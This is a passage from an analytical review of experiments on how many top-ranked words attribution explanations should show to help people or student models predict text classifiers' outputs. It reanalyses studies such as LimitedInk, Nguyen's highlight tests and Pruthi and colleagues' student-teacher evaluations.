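Different people judged each display, so flips don't prove that the extra words were misleading. Suppose every reader has an 80% chance of guessing a review's label correctly, however many words are visible. A group of five would then reach the right answer about 94% of the time, and about 21% of reviews would flip somewhere in the five displays by chance alone. A fairer measure would compare the number of changes in each direction. With integrated gradients, 13 more IMDB reviews changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong between 5 and 40 words.

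### Texts that the model got wrong

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 new workers and 100 misclassified texts from each dataset. They again scored answers against the true label.

| Misclassified texts | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, integrated gradients | 21% | 44% | 31% | 38% | 30% |
| IMDB, random | 19% | 45% | 43% | 49% | 38% |
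| AG News, integrated gradients | 50% | 40% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| AG News, random | 15% | 20% | 26% | 23% | 24% |

A low score here could mean that the explanation worked. If the top words led readers to the model's wrong label, the explanation had conveyed the model's error, but the readers' answer was marked incorrect. Lu and colleagues interpret the results this way and conclude that attribution methods are effective for explaining misclassified texts.

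Readers' accuracy against the true label doesn't show how often they chose the model's label, which is the relevant measure. With five words from integrated gradients, readers failed to identify the true label for 79 of the 100 film reviews, but those failures include ties and votes for "I don't know" as well as votes for the model's label. On AG News, a wrong answer could also be one of the two categories that were neither the true label nor the model's choice.

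The texts were also harder to label. When readers saw 40 words of a misclassified news item, probably most of the text, their accuracy was between 21% and 26% under every ranking. They usually disagreed with the dataset's label or couldn't decide. The choice of words can't explain these low scores, because the readers could see nearly everything. Some of the labels may be doubtful.

The 50% for integrated gradients with five words on AG News is more surprising, because readers guessed the true label in half of the cases where the model had predicted another one. This would make sense if the scores were computed for the true class rather than the predicted class. The two are the same when the model is right. Accuracy fell with each increase in the number of words, to 26% with 40. This is the clearest case in the experiment of readers doing worse as they saw more, and a drop this large is unlikely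 to be due to chance.

### Ten to fifty percent of a long review

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, questioned the common assumption that the shortest rationale is the easiest to understand. They built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that extracts rationales of a chosen length. Both its selector and its predictor are based on BERT.

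To choose k tokens, the selector first gives every token in the text a probability. It then draws a token k times and keeps each token that comes up at least once. Repeated draws can leave fewer than k tokens, so the training also includes a penalty for the wrong length. A second penalty discourages scattered words:

penalty = λ₁ × Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ × ‖sorted(m) − m̂‖

Here mᵢ is 1 if token i is in the rationale and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the switches between selected and unselected tokens. The second term sorts the mᵢ values and compares them with m̂, a list of n − k zeros followed by k ones, where n is the length of the text. This term is zero only if the rationale has exactly k tokens. The two λs weight the penalties. During training, each mᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, which lets the model learn by small adjustments.

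In the invented sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with k = 2, selecting *thin* and *superb* involves three switches between selected and unselected words, while selecting "is superb" involves only one. Both selections have two words, so the training objective favors "is superb" unless losing *thin* makes the prediction worse.

Shen and colleagues trained a separate LimitedInk model for each rationale length (10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text), so a longer rationale doesn't have to contain the shorter one. The sampling technique comes from L2X, the explainer introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018). Vo and colleagues found that L2X ranks words inconsistently when it is trained to select different numbers of words. In one positive review, *amazing* was among the top 5 words, missing from the top 10, and ninth in the top 20. The comparison between lengths in LimitedInk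 may likewise mix the effect of more words with the effect of different ones.

For the human test, Shen and colleagues sampled 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, 110 people guessed the sentiment of the full reviews from the rationales. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden text, so readers couldn't tell how long a review was. No one saw the same review twice. The baseline used random passages with the same total number of words as LimitedInk's rationales, split into about as many pieces.

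When shown 10% of a review, readers chose the right label 61% of the time with LimitedInk and 63% with random passages. They did better with LimitedInk at every greater length. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's reviews that readers identified with how often they were right when they chose that class.

| Share shown | Negative, LimitedInk | Negative, random | Positive, LimitedInk | Positive, random |
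|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Averaged over the two classes, LimitedInk's score rose by 6.5 points when the share of text shown increased from 20% to 30%, by 3.5 points from 30% to 40%, and by 1 point from 40% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suggest that readers have most of the information they need at around 40%. Their suggestion rests mainly on the small gain from 40% to 50%, which combines a fall for negative reviews with a rise for positive ones. The study also didn't test readers on complete reviews, so it is unclear how close they had come to their best possible score.

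The two-point gap between LimitedInk and the random passages at 10% is well within chance. Participants completed 1,169 tasks, each with one review at every length, which gives about 585 answers for LimitedInk at 10% and about as many for the random passages. With samples of that size, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of almost three points. The experiment found no benefit from the shortest rationales, but it didn't show that they were worse than random text.

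Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their t-test appears to compare the labels readers chose, not how often those labels were correct. With "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 2, the averages are 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random passages. Such a test can show that one group answered "negative" more often, but not which group was more accurate, because two groups could choose "negative" equally often and still differ greatly in accuracy.

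The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for these two codes. If every value is 1 or 2 and the average is 1.24, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.43. This may be because readers could also answer that a display was empty, which the instructions attributed to data processing errors. If Shen and colleagues coded that answer as 0, readers would have chosen it for about 16% of the LimitedInk displays and 4% of the random ones. Some of LimitedInk's poor result at 10% would then be due to a technical fault. The coding as 0 is a guess, but the published figures are impossible if every value was 1 or 2.

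### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The film reviews in the two experiments differ greatly in length. *Learning to Explain* reports that IMDB reviews average 231 words, and Lu and colleagues cut them off at 256 tokens. Shen and colleagues used film reviews from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales, which average 774 tokens. BERT can process only 512 tokens, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) shortens the ERASER texts to fit. If Shen and colleagues also shortened the reviews, their rationales were shorter than the full length of the reviews suggests.

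| Share shown | Average IMDB review | Average ERASER review | ERASER review cut to 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 words | 77 tokens | 51 tokens |
| 20% | 46 words | 155 tokens | 102 tokens |
| 40% | 92 words | 310 tokens | 205 tokens |
| 50% | 116 words | 387 tokens | 256 tokens |

Five words are about 2% of an average IMDB review, and 40 words are about 17%, so the shortest rationales in the 2022 experiment were probably about as long as the longest displays in the 2024 one, or longer. The two studies hardly overlap in the number of words they tested, so they can't contradict each other about whether 5 words are better than 40. But readers seem to have learned less from 50 to 80 tokens chosen by LimitedInk than from 5 words chosen by integrated gradients, and that needs explaining.

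How well people guess the label depends partly on how the method chooses words. Integrated gradients can pick strong words from anywhere in a review, while LimitedInk's penalty favours unbroken passages. In a long review, many passages describe the plot, and their wording can sound positive or negative without revealing what the reviewer thought of the film. Shen and colleagues warned their participants about this, using a review that calls a character a loser and mentions a love interest.

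People who marked the evidence in these reviews themselves needed less text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports that annotators marked 7.2% of the words in the original annotations and 31.4% in a later, more comprehensive set. LimitedInk's 50% rationales contained half of the words that annotators had marked, which is what a random half of each review would be expected to contain. The levelling off near 40% may therefore reflect LimitedInk's choice of passages more than how much evidence a reader needs.

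Scoring also accounts for some of the difference. Lu and colleagues counted the majority verdict of five people, whereas Shen and colleagues appear to have averaged individual answers. If readers make independent errors and all reviews are equally hard, individual accuracy of 61% becomes 70% after a vote among five, and a majority score of 74% corresponds to individual accuracy of about 63%. On these assumptions, five words from integrated gradients and a 10% rationale from LimitedInk were almost equally informative. The real effect of voting is probably smaller, because the majority is still wrong when a display misleads most readers.

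The handling of uncertainty has the opposite effect. In the 2022 study, participants who had no idea were expected to guess, and would be right about half the time. In the 2024 study, participants could answer "I don't know", which counted as wrong, so random words scored much lower. If all the failures with five random words from IMDB came from people who didn't know, guessing would have raised accuracy from 25% to about 62%, close to the 63% for random passages in the earlier study.

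### Ten key words per review

Other experiments have compared explainers while keeping the number of words fixed. *Learning to Explain* describes an early example from 2018, in which crowdworkers judged the sentiment of 500 IMDB reviews from only ten words of each, selected by L2X. Excluding the reviews they considered neutral, their judgments matched the output of a small neural network for 84.4% of the reviews.

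Vo and colleagues ran a smaller test of AIM, an explainer that learns a separate weight for each word and each class. They asked 30 university students to guess the sentiment of 50 IMDB reviews from ten key words per review. The classifier, a recurrent neural network, had labelled all 50 correctly. Each student judged the reviews three times, once each with words from AIM, L2X and LIME, and could answer "neutral / can't decide". The published accuracy excludes those answers. The last column below estimates the accuracy if they counted as wrong.

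| Explainer | Accuracy without neutral answers | Neutral answers | Accuracy with neutral answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | about 83% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | about 73% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | about 68% |

AIM comes first either way, but LIME drops from second place to third. Leaving out neutral answers favours an explainer whose words often give readers no clue to the label, because only its clearer displays count. Another weakness of the design is that students who had already seen words from a review could remember them when it came up again. Lu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both took care to prevent this.

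Even by the stricter count, LIME's 68% is far above its 28% with ten words in the 2024 experiment. The two experiments used different readers, classifiers, displays and LIME settings. Vo and colleagues tuned LIME and used 5,000 altered copies of each text, after finding that more copies made its explanations more faithful. Lu and colleagues used the default settings. A poor result with ten LIME words may therefore be due to poorly estimated scores rather than a poor choice of k.

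Ten words can also contain very different amounts of information. LIME lists each word only once, while AIM selects repetitions and synonyms. Vo and colleagues grouped the words by meaning and found that ten words from AIM formed about 2.5 groups on average, compared with 7.7 for LIME. One list in their survey contained *awful*, *horrible* and three instances of *bad*. Such a list makes the sentiment obvious, but half of its words convey the same idea.

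### Guessing the label without understanding the model

Readers can often guess the label of a correctly classified text from their knowledge of English alone, so high scores in these experiments are weak evidence that readers understood the model. They might even guess better from a list of sentiment words that someone wrote without access to the classifier than from a faithful explanation.

The 2018 test compared people's answers with the model's output, but people could still score well just by identifying the true label. The model was right about 90% of the time, so a person who always gave the true label would have agreed with it about 90% of the time, more than the 84.4% achieved by people who saw only the ten words. People who read the complete reviews agreed with the model in 83.3% of cases. The ten words therefore conveyed the sentiment about as well as the full text, but there is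 no sign that they conveyed anything more about the model.

Hidden-text tests can also penalise a faithful explanation. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) reports an experiment with 300 people on words that a classifier associates with the opposite sentiment from what people expect. If *problems* is the model's main evidence for a positive label, an accurate explanation will show it, and readers will probably guess "negative". An explainer that showed *great* instead would score better, even though it described the model less accurately.

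A test of simulatability needs to measure how well people predict the model's output without the explanation. In the standard procedure, as *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes it, participants predict the output first without the explanation and then with it. Showing random words instead of the top ones is a useful way to test whether the choice of words matters, but it doesn't replace the prediction made without an explanation. Someone who can read the whole review may already predict the model's output as well as they would with the explanation.

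Some recent studies with human participants include this step. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people in two phases, but its explanations are sentences that a language model writes about itself. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts on their own, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. The explanations listed concepts and their contributions instead of a varying number of top words. The samples had 20 texts from each dataset, and the model was right on 80% to 90% of them, so each sample had only two to four errors on which participants could show that they understood the model and didn't just know the right answer.

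## Whether marking more or fewer words in the full text helps people predict the model

Readers who can see the whole text can classify it themselves, so they can guess without highlights that a sentiment classifier will label "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. Highlights can help them predict the model only when it disagrees with their judgment or when the text leaves them unsure.

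How often that happens depends on the sample of texts. Suppose there are two classes, and a reader ignores the highlights and simply answers with their own view of each text. If the reader and the model make their errors independently, the reader predicts the model's output correctly at this rate:

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of texts the model classifies correctly, and r is the share the reader classifies correctly. If the model is right on 90% of the texts and the reader on 95%, they agree on 86%, even if the reader knows nothing about the model. If the model is right on half of the texts, they agree on 50% regardless of the reader's skill, which is why researchers include far more wrong predictions than a user would normally see.

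Highlights can also change how people read. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked crowdworkers to classify abstracts and product reviews, some with highlighted passages. Good highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text, and bad ones could reduce it. But highlights saved time, cutting the median time per decision from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds when each page had six long abstracts. These workers classified texts rather than predicting a model, but people who predict a model may also use highlights to save time.

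### Ten highlighted words against twenty

Nguyen asked crowdworkers to guess a classifier's answer from the full text, with either 10 or 20 words highlighted. The texts, classifier and ranking methods stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the cutoff. The classifier was a small neural network, trained either on film reviews or on posts from two internet newsgroups, one about Christianity and the other about atheism. Its accuracy was 83.2% on the reviews and 93.9% on the posts.

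Each display highlighted words chosen by one of five methods: random selection, LIME with 500 altered copies of the text, LIME with 5,000 copies, deleting one word at a time, or the gradient. Five people judged each display, which produced 8,100 judgments of reviews and 7,200 of posts.

Going by the number of judgments, the sample contained 162 reviews, 62 of them misclassified, and 144 posts, 44 of them misclassified. These appear to be all the errors the network made on its test data, and there were too few to make up half the sample. Someone who always gave the true label would have correctly predicted the network's output for 62% of the reviews and 69% of the posts.

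Nguyen reports accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions of each class and draws no conclusion about the number of words. Combining the groups gives these results:

| Source of the words | Reviews, 10 words | Reviews, 20 words | Posts, 10 words | Posts, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 86% | 84% | 75% | 77% |
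| Deletion | 88% | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Gradient | 86% | 85% | 77% | 81% |

Doubling the number of marked words never changed accuracy by more than about four percentage points. Every change was less than twice its standard error, even if we treat all judgments as independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because five people judged each display. Workers also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Doubling the number of words changed their average rating by less than 0.1 for every method and by at most 0.14 for random words.

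The choice of words had a much larger effect. Using the words ranked highest by the gradient instead of random words raised accuracy by more than 30 points on reviews and by 16 to 19 points on posts.

Splitting the results by whether the network was right shows where the small changes came from. The next table averages the results for the three better methods (LIME with 5,000 copies, deletion and the gradient).

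| Network's prediction | Reviews, 10 words | Reviews, 20 words | Posts, 10 words | Posts, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Wrong | 80% | 80% | 73% | 73% |

The extra words made no difference on texts the network got wrong, where readers most need help. On texts it got right, they lowered readers' scores by about three points for reviews and raised them by about four for posts. That pattern would make sense if a few strong words determine the sentiment of a review while many weaker ones determine the topic of a post. But nobody predicted it, and the results for LIME with 500 copies went in the opposite direction on both datasets.

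### Did the workers read the texts?

The results with random highlights suggest that many workers made little use of the rest of the text. On film reviews, workers predicted the network correctly only 52% of the time, ten points less than if they had reported the reviewer's verdict. We can calculate that their answers matched the true label about 56% of the time. People who had read the full reviews would surely have done better.

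The workers had reasons to rely on the highlights. Nguyen paid them $0.03 per judgment and warned them that the system could be wrong. They also had to pass a quiz with obvious examples, such as a review with only words like *brilliant* and *terrific* highlighted. A worker could reasonably conclude that the task was to interpret the highlights.

The experiment therefore resembled the tests that hide the remaining text more than its design suggests. It provides fairly good evidence that 10 and 20 words work about equally well for people who mostly follow the highlights, but less evidence about careful readers. It also had no condition without highlights, so we can't tell how much the highlights added to what people would have guessed from the text alone.

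### How many words a prediction rests on

Nguyen also measured how many words the network needed by deleting words in order of their scores until the predicted label changed. Nguyen calls the share of the text deleted by then the switching point.

With the three better methods, deleting an average of 6.4% to 6.6% of the words in a film review changed its label. Changing the label of a newsgroup post required deleting 22% of the words with the gradient, 26% with LIME and 27% with deletion scores. When words were deleted in random order, the label changed after 68% of a review and 89% of a post. According to Nguyen, the datasets differ because a few words such as *terrific* can reveal sentiment, while the evidence for a topic tends to be spread over more words.

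In a 500-word review, 6.4% is 32 words, and in a 200-word post, 22% is 44 words. For texts of that length, a display of 20 words would usually leave out some of the words that must be removed before the label changes. Readers may not need to see all of them, though. Several words in a review may suggest the same label, and a reader may need only one or two of them to guess it, even if the network's prediction doesn't change until most of them are removed.

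When the network was more confident, more words had to be deleted to change its prediction, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 on reviews for the better methods. Using the switching point as the cutoff would therefore give the longest displays to confident predictions, which workers found easier to guess. After Nguyen controlled for confidence and for whether the network was right, a switching point ten percentage points higher was associated with workers' accuracy on reviews being about 3.7 points lower. This suggests that widely spread evidence is harder to convey, but the analysis didn't include the number of highlighted words, so it can't show whether a longer display would have helped.

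A further experiment kept the number of highlights at ten and varied how many of them were informative. Nguyen took the top ten words by gradient in each film review and replaced some of them with random words from elsewhere. Workers' accuracy, again combined across right and wrong predictions, fell steadily:

| Top words kept | Random words added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 86% |
| 8 | 2 | 80% |
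| 6 | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 6 | 74% |
| 2 | 8 | 65% |

Replacing two good words with arbitrary ones lowered readers' scores by about six points, whereas adding ten lower-ranked words from the same method had lowered them by about one point. Some of the six-point drop came from losing the good words and some from gaining the arbitrary ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Still, for a designer with a ranking of this quality, getting the top ten words right matters more than deciding whether to show ten or twenty.

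Some predictions were hard to guess because the marked words meant little to the workers. In one misclassified review, the top ten words included *quentin* and *clint*, which the network had learned to associate with praise, and most workers guessed wrong. The network also assigned an email from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as *thank*, *discussions* and *seminary*. Workers guessed "atheism", which was clear from the text. Nguyen thinks they would have done better if the display had also shown the words that counted against the prediction, such as *atheists*, or how often each word appeared in the two newsgroups. Marking more supporting words would not provide either kind of information.

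### Highlights that readers study beforehand

In Nguyen's task, the highlights could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this by testing people on new or edited texts. They asked the same questions before and after people saw explanations, and compared the answers.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. For the text task, they predicted how a neural network would classify single sentences from film reviews. LIME always listed five words, so the experiment can't show whether three or ten would have worked better.

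Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the network's output correctly 62.7% of the time. LIME raised this by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9.6 points, so it may have lowered or raised accuracy by several points. When LIME explained predictions of people's incomes from tables of personal data, it significantly improved accuracy, by 11.3 points.

Giving people more information did not clearly help either. A combined explanation, which added a similar training example, a rule and a small edit that would change the prediction, raised accuracy on text by 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. This is at best indirect evidence about longer lists, because the combined explanation added other kinds of explanation rather than marking more words.

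One example shows how an explanation can fail even when it includes the relevant words. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its classification after *bittersweet* became *teary*, *rich* became *vibrant* and *human* became *devoid*, which changed it to negative. LIME's five words included all three that had changed, but each of the five had a weight below 0.04, while the model's starting value was 0.91, so nothing in the list suggested that the edits would matter. After seeing explanations from the various methods, participants gave the right answer in only 7 of 13 cases. LIME had listed nearly half the words in the sentence, so the weights were a more likely cause of its failure than the cutoff.

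Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 explained examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce this problem by giving people a test example after every two training examples. Their 173 participants predicted whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake. People classify these reviews with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the BERT classifier, so participants could not predict the model well by relying on their own judgment.

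In the training phase, participants guessed the model's output, saw the answer and the highlights, and then edited the review to make the model less confident. The output and highlights updated as they typed. In the test phase, they did the same without highlights. One group saw highlights from a simpler linear model trained to imitate BERT, and another saw these highlights plus the 20 words the linear model associated most strongly with each class. The table shows the results for BERT. The second column covers guesses from both phases, which participants made before seeing any highlights for that review. The last two columns cover only the test phase.

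| Shown during training | Output predicted correctly | Predictions changed by edits | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

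None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. The cue words made people much better at changing the model's output, and about one in five edits used one of those words. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations and apply them without understanding how the model combines many factors. Knowing one word that the model associates with fake reviews may be enough to lower its confidence, but predicting its classification requires weighing that word against everything else in the text.

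Inaccurate scores can't fully explain the poor predictions. In another part of the experiment, participants worked with a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight, and the highlights used those weights. Their accuracy was 53.1% without highlights and 54.5% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Arora and colleagues did not vary the cutoff in this experiment either. They highlighted words according to their attribution scores and do not mention a fixed number. One group also saw 40 cue words, but these were chosen from the model's general behavior and often did not appear in the review being read. The gain from them therefore isn't evidence that highlighting 40 more words in a text would help. It does suggest that some of the space in an explanation could be better used for words that matter across many texts.

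### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest experimental comparison between a short and a long explanation. Participants tried to predict a model's price estimates for apartments in New York City. The model added up the contributions of an apartment's features. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the weight of each feature, while others saw the model's predictions without the weights. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

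In the first experiment, 998 people worked with one of these four displays, and another 252 had no model. The researchers measured each person's error as the difference between the model's predicted price and the person's guess at it. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights had the smallest errors. People who saw all eight features with their weights had the largest, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to more typical American levels, produced the same pattern.

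This is good evidence that a longer list can make a model harder to predict. But the short list fully described a two-feature model. A top-k explanation would be more like showing two weights of the eight-feature model and hiding the other six, which would still affect the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't test such a display. It might have worked almost as well for the typical apartments in the experiment, because they chose ones for which both models gave the same rounded price, but it would work less well where the hidden features mattered.

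The two lists also differed in more than their number of features. The eight-feature model lowered the predicted price for each additional room, to compensate for the overlap between the room count and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. This may have confused people, and a longer list without it might have caused less trouble. In text, readers may also be able to handle more than eight highlighted words if they already know what most of them mean.

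### Noticing the model's mistakes

Someone can predict a model well without noticing when it is wrong. The apartment experiments measured the two abilities separately by asking people what the model would predict and what they thought the apartment was worth. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. A participant who noticed the error should have given a much lower estimate than the model's.

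In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who didn't, and the number of features seemed to have little effect. The group that could predict the two-feature model best was therefore not the best at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the model distracted people from the unusual apartment. Their final experiment, with 800 participants, supports this. It used only the two-feature model, and people who saw the weights again made smaller corrections. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

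The order of the steps may also matter. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer reduced their corrections. In a comparable design for text, readers would give their own label before seeing the highlights, which would at least make it harder to skip the text.

Nguyen's results can't show whether readers noticed mistakes. Workers correctly guessed the network's output for about 80% of the misclassified reviews, but they didn't have to give the true label. With the Steve Martin review, for example, a worker could correctly answer "positive" from the highlights without noticing that the reviewer was disappointed. An experiment on cutoffs would need to ask for both labels to find out whether more highlights lead people to spot errors or only to repeat them.

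In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested whether highlights could help people recognise a bad model. Participants saw the same text twice, each time with up to three fragments highlighted for a different neural network. Both networks had given the same label, and participants said which network seemed more reasonable. A confident right answer scored 1, a confident wrong answer −1, and no preference 0.

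For product reviews, the best explanation method scored an average of 0.07, which was not significantly better than the 0.02 for random highlights. The crowdworkers could hardly tell the two networks apart, even though their F1 scores differed noticeably (0.90 and 0.81). Students who judged abstracts of scientific papers did somewhat better when both networks were right, with the best method scoring 0.24, but no method stood out when both were wrong. Since the limit was always three fragments, the experiment doesn't show whether more fragments would have helped people spot the worse model.

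It did show that when two explanations were about equally good, participants tended to prefer the one with more highlighted fragments. One method often highlighted fewer than three, particularly for the better network, which hurt its results. A cutoff that produces different numbers of highlights for different models could likewise mislead people into favoring explanations with more highlights, even when they are no better.

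People's opinions of a display are also a poor guide to how much it helps them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On text, the estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 ranged from a loss of 2.9 points in accuracy to a gain of 5.2. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), where people judged explanations of a system that detects fake reviews, one participant asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why they were relevant. Requests like this can show what confuses readers, but choosing between 10 and 20 highlights still requires testing how well readers predict the model with each.

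## Tests that use language models as the readers

Comparing cutoffs with human readers takes many judgments. Nguyen collected 15,300 to compare 10 highlighted words with 20, and Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 per dataset to compare five display lengths. Measuring how the best cutoff changes with the attribution method and the length of the text would take many more.

Some researchers therefore replace the human reader with a model. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict the outputs of text classifiers in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Each setting had 20 predictions, so the same number of human answers would have cost almost $15,000 at the $0.03 per judgment that Nguyen paid. ConSim tests explanations made of concepts, which are directions in a model's internal representations that people can describe in words, but the same procedure works for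 top tokens.

These tests usually report a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Treviso and Martins (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *The Explanation Game*. They gave only the selected words to a "layperson", a linear model that adds up a weight for each word to predict the classifier's label. They kept this model simple because a more powerful reader could do well even with bad explanations.

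The weakness of this design is that an explanation can act as a code for the label. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the example of an explanation that marks the first token for one label and the second token for the other. A reader trained on such explanations would soon predict every label correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Nguyen's human task has a milder form of this problem.

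Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the reader explanations only during training. A "teacher" model labels a set of texts, and an attribution method marks the important tokens in each. A "student" model learns from the labels and marks, then predicts the teacher's labels for new texts without any marks. The gain from the explanations is the student's accuracy minus that of a student trained on the labels alone.

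### Student models and the top 10% of tokens

The teacher in the main experiment was a BERT classifier for IMDB film reviews with an accuracy of 93.5%. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods and kept the top 10% of tokens from each, so that every method gave the student the same amount of information. That is about 23 words in an average review.

The students used the marks in one of two ways. In multitask learning, a student had to predict which tokens were marked as well as the label. In attention regularisation, the training adjusted the student's attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to its representation of the text:

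loss = prediction loss + λ × KL(marks ‖ student's attention)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's attention is from the target, and λ sets how much this difference counts. The target divides attention equally among the marked tokens. If *thin* and *superb* are marked in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", each gets half and the other seven words get almost nothing.

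After training on 1,000 reviews with attention regularisation, a BERT student without explanations matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. Integrated gradients raised agreement to 92.6%, and marking the tokens with the highest attention weights in the teacher raised it to 93.9%. LIME did not help (91.3%). A code that marked the opening tokens for positive reviews and the next few for negative ones lowered agreement to 82.8%, so that trick did not improve the score on this test.

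Pruthi and colleagues also varied the percentage of tokens, using students trained on 2,000 reviews. The table gives the results for attention regularisation. Without explanations, the student scored 92.6%.

| Source of the marks | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
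| Layer conductance | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| LIME | 93.0% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Gradient norm | 92.8% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Gradient times input | 92.5% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

Pruthi and colleagues used this test to check their ranking of the methods, and attention weights did come first at every percentage. The gain also varied with the cutoff. Averaged over the six methods, it fell from about 0.9 points with 5% of the tokens to 0.1 points with 40%. The pattern was similar with multitask learning, where the average gain was 0.4 points at 5%, 0.6 at 10% and zero at 40%. But attention weights worked slightly better with each increase under multitask learning, with scores rising from 94.0% to 94.9%.

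The decline under attention regularisation may come from the way the student receives the marks. In a 200-token review, a 5% cutoff marks 10 tokens and gives each a tenth of the target. A 40% cutoff marks 80 tokens and gives each an eightieth, so the top-ranked token gets the same weight as the 80th-ranked. This discards the ranking among the marked tokens, which a display for people could preserve by using darker shades for higher scores.

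Another experiment supports this explanation. When Pruthi and colleagues used all of the teacher's attention weights instead of equal marks on the top 10%, students trained on 500 reviews did 0.9 points better (p = 0.03). With 2,000 reviews, the advantage was only 0.1 points. The student could use the weights that the cutoff discarded, at least when training data was scarce.

In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) used no cutoff and trained student models to match the whole attribution profile. They also adjusted the attribution method, combining the teacher's attention weights in whatever way helped the student most. With 500 IMDB reviews, this raised the students' median accuracy from 81.7% to 91.5%. But when the full profiles came from integrated gradients, students trained on 1,000 or 2,000 reviews did slightly worse than students without explanations.

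### Thirty people in the student's place

Pruthi and colleagues ran a small version of their test with people. Each of 30 crowdworkers saw 60 film reviews. The workers could study an explanation of the classifier's prediction for 40 of the reviews, and had to guess the prediction without an explanation for the other 20. The classifier had mislabelled half of the reviews, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%.

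There were three groups of about ten workers. Those who had studied LIME explanations guessed 68% of the predictions correctly, those who had studied attention weights 69%, and those who had studied randomly chosen words 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that explanations do not definitively help people simulate text classifiers. No group studied the reviews and predictions without marked words, so the study can't show whether the marked words helped.

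The study was also far too small to detect an effect like the one in the student models. For BERT students, attention weights improved accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.6 points. If people answer about 70% of questions correctly, a study would need roughly 4,900 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point difference between two groups. This study had about 200. The student models also learned from hundreds or thousands of reviews, more than any crowdworker would read.

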